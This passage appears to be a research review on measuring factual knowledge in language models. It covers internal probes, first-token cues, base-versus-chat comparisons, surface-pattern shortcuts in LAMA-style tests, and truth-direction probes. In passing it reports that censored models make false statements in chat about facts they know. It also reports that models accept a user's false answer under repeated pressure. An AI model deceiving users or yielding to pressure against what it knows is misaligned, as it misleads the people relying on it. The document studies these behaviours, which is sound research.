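In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the evidence for storage is a correct output in a helpful context. *Inside-Out* instead looks for knowledge that doesn't appear in the output at all. It scores a model's knowledge of a question by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher / all pairs

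The ranking can come from the model's output, such as the probability of each answer, or from an internal probe. In the study, knowledge counts as hidden if the probe ranks answers better than every output-based method.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was not among them. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best output-based method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

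One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma's output and the probe scored six answers.

| Answer | Correct | Probability in the output | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
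| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

The output probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 answers. For about 7% of questions across the whole study, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, even though the model assigned it a probability below 1% and never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

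The Volvo example also shows that a perfect ranking doesn't prove memory. The question contains the word "Volvo", so a probe that favours answers resembling the question would do well without any information about the bus. Not all the other questions contain such a hint, but the researchers used only one wording of each. The result is good evidence that these small models have information about correct answers that their output doesn't express, though it doesn't show that a better prompt could get the models to give those answers.

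### Giving the model the first token

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often say it after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with 16 instruction-tuned models. They prefilled the reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so that the cue was never the whole answer.

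On three sets of English questions, supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Random first tokens lowered accuracy. The cue worked best when the model had already ranked the correct token highly. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand.

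A first token also narrows the possible answers. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and gave the model two starts for each question, the correct one and the other question's. They matched the two starts by the probability the model had assigned to each, and used only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely choices.

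Both starts changed the model's original answer about equally often. But the model continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, against 50% by chance. The four models therefore had some information about the answers, though not necessarily about most of them. A model could produce these figures by recognizing the correct start in only a fifth to a third of the questions, if it always continued that start more confidently and favoured either start at random in the remaining questions.

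Another comparison also suggests that many of the corrected errors are recall failures. The researchers let two Llama models reason through each question 16 times without a cue. The smaller model found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the larger model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since a single correct attempt in 16 counted as a success.

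The method can't improve answers in practice because the tester needs the correct answer to provide the cue. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters instead, a correct answer was among the candidates for two-thirds of the questions. But the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one, so its confidence couldn't be used to reliably pick the correct answer.

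### Recognizing a fact and producing it

A model may also accept a correct answer that it can't produce. Davidson and colleagues taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. During training, they tested whether each model could produce the cure when asked and whether it could judge if a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learned to judge answers first. For a time, some could do this well while producing almost no correct answers. When the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

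GPT 5.4 showed a similar difference. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected altered ones 88% of the time, an average accuracy of 84%.

Much of this difference comes from guessing. If GPT 5.4 recognized only the scores it could also produce and guessed right on half of the others, it would reach 75%. The remaining nine points suggest that it recognized some scores it could not produce. Partial knowledge may be enough for this, since a model that has stored only the winner can reject an altered score that names the wrong one.

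A model can also accept an answer because it is familiar, even though it is no longer right. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the cure in the training text with a new one, the models switched to producing the new cure but accepted both as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a related mistake with the weekly American song charts. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was chosen at random from the top ten. The false versions in a true-or-false test should therefore include wrong answers that the training text links to the same question.

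## Base models completing text and chat models answering questions

If a base model completes statements of fact better than a chat model answers questions about them, instruction tuning may have damaged the chat model's recall, or the chat format may be a worse way to test it. To find out which, a tester has to give the same model both kinds of prompt.

### Four combinations of model and prompt

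| | Completion prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fair, because it resembles pretraining text | Usually unfair, because the model has not learned the markers |
| Tuned model | Possible, but unlike the prompts used in tuning | Fair, because tuning used this format |

A base model can fail in the chat format for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter base model in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) has all-zero vectors for its chat markers. It can't detect where the user's turn ends, so it writes out the role labels as ordinary text and repeats them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish.

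The other three combinations allow two comparisons:

- effect of the weights = base model by completion − tuned model by completion
- effect of the interface = tuned model by completion − tuned model by chat

The two effects add up to the difference between a base model completing text and a tuned model answering in chat.

The same completion prompt is less familiar to a chat model than to a base model. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) leaves out chat templates in its main experiments to keep its models comparable. But in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), using the chat template raised Llama-3.1-8B's validity score for judging résumés from 0.62 to 0.78, and Gemma-2-2B's from 0.29 to 0.58. Judging résumés doesn't test recall, but the result shows that a plain completion prompt can understate what a tuned model can do. Comparing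 base and chat models on the same completion prompt may therefore exaggerate the effect of their different weights.

### A competition in recalling facts

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad describe their entry in a 2026 competition. Entrants could use models with up to 32 billion parameters, but could not use search or train the models further. For each subject and relation, the model had to give every correct answer. The six relations were a place's area, a venue's seating capacity, a country's neighbours, the stock exchanges that list a company, the city where a person died, and the winners of an award. Area and capacity each required one number within 5% of the reference. Nearly a fifth of the items, such as the city of death of a living person, had no answer.

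If S is the set of answers given, G the reference set and T the number of matches, the score for an item is:

F₁ = 2T / (|S| + |G|)

An empty answer scores 1 if the reference is also empty and 0 otherwise. If a country has four neighbours and a model lists three, two of them correct, the model scores 4/7, or 0.57.

The researchers prompted the base version of Gemma-3-27B with a few complete statements, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by the unfinished "The total area of Vygozero is". They sampled 64 to 256 continuations and kept the answers that appeared often enough. They prompted the tuned version in chat with a definition of the relation, six worked examples and varying hints. It then marked each candidate answer yes or no, and a statistical model fitted to training data helped choose the final set.

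| Relation | Tuned, chat | Base, completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchanges | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| Neighbouring countries | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |
| All items | 0.568 | 0.684 | 0.116 |

The base model did better than the chat model on every relation. The gap was largest where the answer had to be an exact quantity and smallest for neighbouring countries, where both versions did well.

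### What the difference of 0.116 compares

The two columns come from different systems, so the overall difference reflects the weights, the interface and everything else the researchers changed. They also ran the tuned model in the completion system, where it scored 0.085 lower than the base model, which implies a score of about 0.60. The remaining drop of 0.03 or so comes from replacing the completion system with the chat system.

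In the same test, the drop after tuning was also 0.085 for Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and zero for Gemma-2-27B. Gemma-2-27B is about the same size as Gemma-3-27B, so the drop seems to depend on how the developers tuned each model.

A smaller test, on the areas of 100 places, covers all three usable combinations with simpler methods. The researchers tried several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers for each fact and took the most common one. The table gives the percentage correct with each model's best wording.

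| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71 | 66 | 63 |

Changing the interface moved the tuned models' scores by at most five points, and not always in the same direction. Changing the weights lowered the Gemma 3 models' scores by 30 and 40 points. The other two models lost 5 and 8 points, which could be chance, since each point represents a single fact. The interface also mattered little for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a tuned model that scored 0.613 in the competition by chat and 0.615 by completion. On this task, the weights account for most of the gap in the Gemma 3 family.

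### Forgotten or outranked

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma-3-27B forgot facts. The base model gave the right area at least once in its 8 to 12 attempts for 95% of the places, but the tuned model in chat did so for only 69%.

A dozen attempts can easily miss an answer that the model still ranks fairly high. Tuning also tends to make a model's answers less varied. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of the probabilities for an answer's first token in successive versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Entropy is higher when the probability is more spread out, and it fell from 3.6 in the base model to 1.9 after the last stage of tuning. A model with such concentrated probabilities may give the same wrong number twelve times even though the right one ranks second.

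In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence on what repeated sampling misses. They used reinforcement learning to further train three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding short correct answers to factual questions. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%.

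Before this training, some right answers never appeared in 128 attempts. Afterwards, the models gave 6% to 13% of these as their first choice, although the training had not covered those facts. Some of these successes may be better guesses. But with 256 attempts per question, the original models came close to the retrained ones, so the training had mostly moved existing answers up the ranking. If further training can move right answers up, instruction tuning may have moved some of Gemma's right answers down. The loss of 30 points shows that tuning changed which answer came first, but it doesn't show whether the facts are gone.

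Yang and colleagues also found that training after pretraining can help recall, at least when it rewards correct short answers. The training didn't help on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions on which the models started at around 4% to 5%. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so the study can't show how they compare with their base versions.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares tuned models with their base versions on questions about population statistics and finds that the tuned models did as well or better in all six families. On some tasks, however, tuning raised the score from zero. A model that scores zero may have failed to produce a usable answer, so part of the improvement could come from following instructions better.

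### Other explanations for the gap

A chat model that begins its answer with a polite sentence may reach its token limit before it states the fact. In one condition of *The Powerless Noise* (2026), which tests question answering with supplied documents, Llama 2 scored 9% with its chat template and 55% after the researchers raised the limit on reply length. Reply length is unlikely to explain Gemma's result in the competition, because the chat system forced the model to write its answers in a fixed data format.

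Caution is another possible explanation. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic problems. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on average, and the three models chose "Unknown" for 35% of the problems. Without the option, they got about 66% of those problems right. Guessing would get 50% right, so the models could solve only about a third of them. The researchers attribute the overuse of "Unknown" to instruction tuning. On multiple-choice questions, including many about science and medicine, the extra option lowered accuracy by no more than about four points.

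Caution doesn't explain the pattern of Gemma's losses well. It should lower scores most where the model may leave the answer empty, but the largest gaps were in area and capacity, where every item has a numerical answer. These two relations also have exactly one answer per item, so the tuned model can't have lost points there by giving too many or too few. For award winners, which can require hundreds of names, the length of the list may explain part of the difference.

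Prompt tuning, where the researchers' choice of prompts favours one model, is harder to rule out. They designed the completion system around the base model and then ran it on the tuned one, but they adjusted its thresholds for each model. In the smaller test, they chose each model's best wording from its results on the same 100 facts. This helps models whose results vary a lot between wordings, and it could produce a gap of a few points, but probably not one of 30.

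### When the chat template makes a difference

Huang and colleagues found a larger effect of the interface than Khalil and Mourad did, but on a different measure. They gave base and tuned models 22,267 trivia questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
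| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They attribute most of the increase to the weights. But in LLaMA-3-8B, only 90 of the 619 additional confident errors appeared without the chat template, so the weights alone account for about 15% of the increase. By the same calculation, the weights account for about half the increase in Mistral-7B and a third in Qwen3-8B.

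Even this division is uncertain, because the prompts differed in other ways. Only the base models' prompts included two worked examples. The base and chat prompts also included an instruction to give only the name, which the tuned models' completion prompt lacked. Without it, the tuned models may have given longer answers, which usually have a lower average probability, so the middle column may leave out some confident errors.

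The study's results conflict on whether tuning lowered accuracy. In one table, Mistral-7B falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning, but in another it improves on both of the question sets that make up that total.

A chat format can also improve a model's accuracy when a prompt is confusing. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested four small models on multiple-choice science questions with two worked examples. Under one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell to 37% when the examples came directly before the question. Presenting the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation, with each answer as the assistant's reply, raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so the low score came from the prompt's layout.

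### Earlier turns in the conversation

A question in chat often follows other messages, and these can change the answer too. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with facts that a model stated correctly when asked in two different wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer for up to four turns. As soon as the model accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several ways.

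Two models that accepted the false answer at similar rates differed widely in how often they corrected it. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer in 96% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B in 93%. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama gave the right answer in 8% of those cases, while the DeepSeek model gave it in all of them.

In a more controlled test, the researchers took 46 cases in which Llama had accepted a falsehood and asked it the same final question after four different histories.

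| History before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 of 46 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| The original question and a neutral reply | 42 of 46 |
| None | 41 of 46 |

Llama had given all 46 facts correctly at the start and its weights did not change, so its errors after the full conversation can't mean that it lacked the facts. The corresponding differences for a Qwen model and another DeepSeek model were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the size of the effect in Llama may not be typical.

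The wording of the pressure also mattered. Two of the researchers wrote twelve single-turn alternatives to the standard contradiction. On average, these lowered the rate at which three models accepted the falsehood by 13, 22 and 29 points. The results describe what a model answers under particular conditions, and Dutta and colleagues make no claim about how the models store facts.

### Why a chat answer can be wrong

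A model that fails to give a fact may still have stored it. GPT-5, for example, sometimes failed to recall facts that it could complete in a Wikipedia passage. In such cases, more attempts or a different prompt may produce the right answer. If they never do, the model may not have stored the fact, although even 128 failed attempts don't prove this.

A model may also interpret a request differently than the tester meant. Similarly, asking about the next word of a sentence is a different task from continuing the sentence. "In which city did she die?" suggests that the person is dead, so a model may try to name a city even if it has learned that she is alive. In the competition, the completion prompt avoided this by asking for the city "or none if alive". After a long argument, a model may assume it is meant to accept the user's claim for the rest of the conversation. Rewording the question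 or removing the earlier turns can correct such errors without changing what the model knows.

Finally, developers may have trained the model not to state the fact. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that censored models make false statements in chat about facts they can give in other formats.

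## Correct completions that do not come from knowing the fact

A chat model can get a fact wrong even though it has stored it. The opposite error is also possible. A model that has learned nothing about Astrid Lindgren can still complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", because the name looks Swedish. The lower-bound reading, which goes back to Petroni and colleagues and their LAMA test, treats each correct answer as proof of a stored fact. Written out, the argument is:

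- The model gave the right answer.
- Only the stored fact could have produced that answer.
- So the model has stored the fact.

The claim that only the stored fact could have produced the answer is often false. A surface pattern, a regularity of wording, names or frequency, can lead to the same answer. Suppose a prompt retrieves a share r of the tested facts, and surface patterns give the right answer for a share g of the rest. The accuracy a is then:

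a = r + (1 − r) × g

If a model retrieves 20% of the facts (r) and completes 15% of the rest correctly without retrieving them (g), its accuracy is 32%. That is higher than the share of facts it has stored if it has stored 25%, but lower if it has stored 40% and retrieves only half of them. The accuracy alone doesn't show which is the case, so it isn't a lower bound on the share stored.

| Surface pattern | Possible lucky answer | Control that exposes it |
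|---|---|---|
| Template prior | "Emma Clarke was born in" → London | Remove the subject or replace it with "she" |
| Suggestive name | "Hiroshi Tanaka is a citizen of" → Japan | Use invented names |
| Answer inside the subject | "The Fiat Panda is produced by" → Fiat | Delete facts with such overlaps |
| Frequent answer | "Her native language is" → French | Make every answer correct equally often |
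| Answers learned by an optimized prompt | The commonest answer in the training facts | Optimize a prompt for a model with random weights |

### The template prior and frequent answers

The template prior is the answer a prompt's wording favours regardless of the subject. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured it in BERT-large by blanking out the subject as well as the answer, leaving only the template, such as "was born in". They then compared the model's predictions with those it made when the subject was included.

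If many people in a test come from London, a model that knows their birthplaces will often predict London, but so will one that only follows the template. Cao and colleagues therefore built a second test with LAMA's 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often. On this test, BERT's predictions with and without the subject still had a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. For an average relation, the five most common correct answers covered 8% of the prompts, while BERT's five most common predictions covered 52%.

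BERT's accuracy was 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the test with evenly distributed answers. Only part of this drop comes from losing lucky guesses. The even test also contains more rare answers, and models recall rare facts less reliably.

The template prior can also hide a fact. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024), BERT wrongly gives the Albanians' religion as Christian because the template favours that answer. The study estimates the prior by putting a meaningless subject into the prompt, then removes the prior's influence from the model's internal representation. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) used prompts without a subject to show that the problem affects both handwritten and automatically optimized prompts.

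In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) looked for the same tendency in 16 BERT-type models. They tested facts with both fixed templates and sentences from Wikipedia. The models gave the same answers for different subjects much more often with templates than with Wikipedia sentences. The models that repeated answers least were the most accurate.

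On the larger of two collections that include both templates and Wikipedia sentences, average accuracy was 11% with the templates and 21% with the sentences. The sentences also contain more clues, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that twice as many facts were retrieved. For example, the template "Tan Jiexi (born" leaves open whether a date or a place should follow. The Wikipedia sentence gives the day and month, leaves out the year, and adds that Tan is a Chinese singer-songwriter.

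Frequency also affects a model's predictions before the final layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, read out the most probable token after each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens accounted for over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. These ten tokens are mostly words like "the", so the study doesn't show that "London" or "French" becomes a default answer in the same way.

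### Names that give away the answer

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT correctly named French as the language of the actor Jean Marais, but named Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. For three other French-speaking actors, it named Albanian, Spanish and English. Its one correct answer in five is therefore weak evidence that it knew anything about Marais.

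Questions in which a name hints at the answer were removed from LAMA in two steps. In one step, a string filter deleted every question whose subject contained the answer, such as what Christmas Island is named after. This filter removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

A name filter was then applied to questions about birthplace, place of death, nationality and language. It inserted each part of the person's name into the prompt "[X] is a common name in the following language:", or a version with "city" or "country", and dropped the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions. The filter removed 58% of the questions about native language.

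| Test | BERT-base | BERT-base with entity vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| After the string filter | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| After both filters | 20.2% | 28.2% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced each subject's name with a vector calculated from Wikipedia, so BERT couldn't see the spelling. This version's accuracy hardly changed after filtering, which suggests that the remaining questions weren't much harder in themselves. Most of ordinary BERT's nine-point drop therefore probably came from losing the clues in the names.

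The filters also remove facts that a model could guess but has stored anyway. BERT may have learned which language Jean Marais spoke, for example. So the 20.2% is BERT's accuracy on questions where guessing is harder, not the share of all LAMA facts it knows.

Newer models can use the same clues. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that large language models have rich knowledge of how names relate to nationality and other attributes. But even people find it hard to tell Argentine from Uruguayan names, according to *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026). A test limited to people from those two countries would therefore make this kind of guess less likely to succeed.

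### Prompts that learn the answers

In early research on LAMA, some groups trained the prompt itself to get more correct answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed OptiPrompt, which replaces a template's words with a few vectors. It trains these vectors on 800 facts for each relation to improve BERT's predictions. BERT's weights stay the same, and none of the training facts appear in LAMA.

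OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA to 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for useful prompt words. If accuracy is read as a lower bound on what a model knows, BERT had stored at least 48.6% of the LAMA facts, 6.4 percentage points more than AutoPrompt had shown.

This conclusion requires that the training facts give no help with the test facts. Learning that Dante was born in Florence does indeed reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. But several hundred facts about one relation reveal which answers are common and which names tend to go with them. Zhong and colleagues measured how far this information goes without any facts from pretraining:

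- Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on LAMA.
- A naive Bayes classifier, which also learns which words in a subject's name go with which answers, scored 24.6%. For "member of" it reached 59.6%, apparently by connecting "football" with FIFA.
- OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on a network with BERT's design but random weights, using a slightly reduced test. With the real BERT, it scored 50.8% on that test.

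A network with random weights has stored no facts, so the prompt must have learned the answers from its training facts. Nearly all of these correct answers were the most common one. For example, the random network got 72.3% of the continents right by always answering "Antarctica".

AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, but its prompts can still draw correct answers from a model that doesn't know the fact. With the real BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer over 95% of the time. One of them, a string containing "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", produced "bishop" for every person in the test.

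Adding one word to a prompt can have a similar effect. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised BERT's share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer in 27.3% of cases.

Zhong and colleagues then divided the facts in LAMA into easy and hard. A fact was easy if at least one of three models fitted only to the training facts could predict it, and hard otherwise. The three models were the naive Bayes classifier and two versions of BERT, one with its weights randomized before training and the other with its word vectors randomized. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

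| Prompt | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

Compared with the handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt gained 27 points on the easy facts but only 2 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from learning the distribution of answers. OptiPrompt gained a further 7 points on the easy facts and 6 on the hard ones, so it may also retrieve more stored facts. This is uncertain, because the hard facts may follow patterns that the three control models did not learn.

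The split also shows that the new wording with which Jiang and colleagues gained 60 points on religion did more than trigger the most common answer. Always giving that answer would score 53.7%, but the new wording also raised accuracy on the hard facts about religion, which don't include that answer, from 1.4% to 35.6%.

Cao and colleagues are more critical of such gains. Across three sets of prompts, accuracy on LAMA was higher when the model's answers to prompts without a subject more closely matched the distribution of correct answers. For citizenship, replacing "is ___ citizen" with "returned to ___" raised accuracy from 0% to 43.6%. They see this change as fitting the prompt to the test, since returning to a country is weak evidence of citizenship.

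However, grammar may explain much of this gain. "Is ___ citizen" calls for an adjective such as "French", but LAMA accepts only "France". BERT could therefore score zero with the old wording even if it knew every person's citizenship.

### Sorting completions by their likely source

Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method for collecting completions that probably came about in different ways. It uses three criteria:

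- Fact completion: the predicted word is a possible answer.
- Confidence: the same answer is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the prompt.
- No shortcut: the model has probably memorized the fact, and no filter finds a surface pattern that would give the answer.

Together these define four kinds of prediction, shown here with examples from GPT-2 XL.

| Kind | How it meets the criteria | Example |
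|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Not a fact completion | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → other |
| Guesswork | A possible answer, but not confident | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Confident, but based on a shortcut | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → Canada |
| Exact fact recall | Confident and correct, with no shortcut found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore |

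To detect a template prior, PRISM replaces the subject with a word such as "he", "she" or "it" and checks whether the original answer is still among the top ten predictions. Its name and overlap filters resemble those of Poerner and colleagues. It uses how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether a model has memorized a fact.

The examples of heuristics recall all use invented subjects. GPT-2 XL can't have learned the citizenship of Balo Windhair, for example, because nobody by that name appears in Wikidata, the database the researchers checked. It still named Canada for five different wordings of the prompt, which also shows that consistent answers don't prove that a model knows a fact.

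The filters also missed 1,771 confident predictions that GPT-2 XL made about invented subjects. Some have an obvious source, such as the prediction that the field of "Nina Schopenhauer" is philosophy. More than half were about which country an invented city is the capital of. The researchers suspect that the sound or spelling of a city's name can suggest a country, but their name filter covers only people's names.

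They then examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to find out where GPT-2 XL stores its knowledge. The model had completed all of them correctly, and the earlier work treated this as recall. The filters found a possible shortcut for 510:

- 335 with a template prior
- 155 with a suggestive name
- 20 with both

Another check found 365 facts that the model was unlikely to have memorized because their subjects were so obscure. Since 172 facts were in both groups, 703 of the 1,209 facts, or 58%, failed at least one check. A further 478 passed both, and the remaining 28 seem to have had no page-view figure.

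The model may have known some of the facts behind the 703. A possible shortcut doesn't show that the model used it, and looking at the top ten predictions makes the filters easy to trigger. But the 478 may include guesses, because each fact came with only one wording and the researchers couldn't check for confidence. Eight of the 1,209 prompts contained the word "not". One of these called for a field outside a medical association's expertise, but the test counted "medicine" as correct.

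### Different processing inside the model

Saynova and colleagues next used causal tracing, the method used in the earlier work on where facts are stored. The experimenter adds noise to the vectors for the prompt's subject, which usually makes the original answer less probable, and then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones raise the probability again.

For exact fact recall, the middle layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as in the earlier work. For guesswork, the late layers at the prompt's last token mattered more. For heuristics recall, no single position was decisive.

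In a separate test, they blocked the prompt's last position from using information from the subject. The answer's probability fell by up to 80% for exact fact recall and 40% for guesswork, but hardly at all for heuristics recall, and it rose for answers that came from the template prior.

The average result for a roughly equal mix of the three kinds of fact completion looked much like the result for exact fact recall, although two-thirds of the sample was not exact fact recall. A researcher who selects facts only by whether the model completes them correctly could therefore draw conclusions about recall that don't apply to most of the sample.

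The kinds also differed in their subjects. The exact facts were all about fairly well-known subjects, the guesses were about obscure ones, and the heuristics examples were about subjects that don't exist. Some of the differences in results may therefore come from how familiar the model is with the subject. The results also varied with how probable the prediction was, even within the same kind. Comparing guessed and recalled facts about equally well-known people would separate these influences better.

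### Whether question prompts suffer less

All of these controls used unfinished statements. No study seems to have measured the same surface patterns in both continuation prompts and question prompts, so nobody knows whether questions are less vulnerable.

A chat model can answer a question by saying that it doesn't know, which should reduce guessing. But a question that asks for a country steers guesses towards countries, so a guess based on Astrid Lindgren's name is more likely to be "Sweden". Better guesses could also explain some of the gain from questions in the earlier test on 931 places, if place names suggest countries, as the results with invented capitals indicate.

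Chat models clearly guess when asked questions. *NameBERT* (2026) examined the 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o got 33.6% right. Its wrong names had much the same overall mix of origins as the correct names. This would happen if the model used clues in each question to pick a plausible name, but also if it guessed at random from names with the right overall mix.

*PhantomBench* (2026) asks about terms and entities that don't exist. If a model breaks a term into its parts and guesses a meaning from them, the benchmark puts the reply in a separate category and counts it as a form of abstention. If the term were real, a test of factual recall might count the same kind of guess as correct.

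Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked three current chat models whether they recognized names, some of them invented, and told them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognize 5% of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. Some of these claims may be right, because the researchers excluded only invented names shared with fairly prominent people.

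The same models were more careful in another task. They read short texts about a named person and had to label the person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text. The correct label was "cannot determine" when the text didn't include the information. None of the models inferred occupation, age group or country from an invented name, although the names had been matched to particular regions. But they often inferred gender. GPT-5.6 Luna withheld a gender label in only 68% of cases across all names. Because the task offered a way to abstain, it doesn't show what the models would do if simply asked for a country.

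Some controls work less well with questions. "She was born in" is a natural start to a sentence, but a chat model given the question "In which country was she born?" will probably respond with a request to identify "she". Invented names are easier to use in both formats. If a model names a country for more invented people when asked a question than when completing a statement, the difference must come from guessing, because there is no fact to recall.

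## Reading knowledge from internal activations instead of answers

A model may name the right country by guessing, or name the wrong one even though it has stored the right one. Researchers try to get around both problems with an internal probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the model's activations (the vectors inside it) instead of its answer. The probe in *Inside-Out*, for example, ranked possible answers better than the model's own output did.

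### Building a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They ran 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France.") and half false, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the activation at the last token, the full stop, because only the activation there can depend on the whole statement. Each of the model's 32 layers produces its own activation, which consists of 4,096 numbers. For each layer, they trained a classifier on 1,116 statements and tested it on the other 478.

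The classifier computes

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation of the training statements, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights w. Researchers call w a truth direction, because moving an activation along it raises the estimated probability that the statement is true.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one scores higher. The knowledge score in *Inside-Out* is also a share of pairs. If two true statements score 3 and 5 and two false ones score 1 and 4, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC near 0 means that the probe consistently ranks false statements above true ones. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to all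 four would leave it at 0.75, although a threshold of 3.5 would then label every statement true.

A classifier with thousands of weights and about a thousand training examples might find a pattern in anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes do detect something the model has learned.

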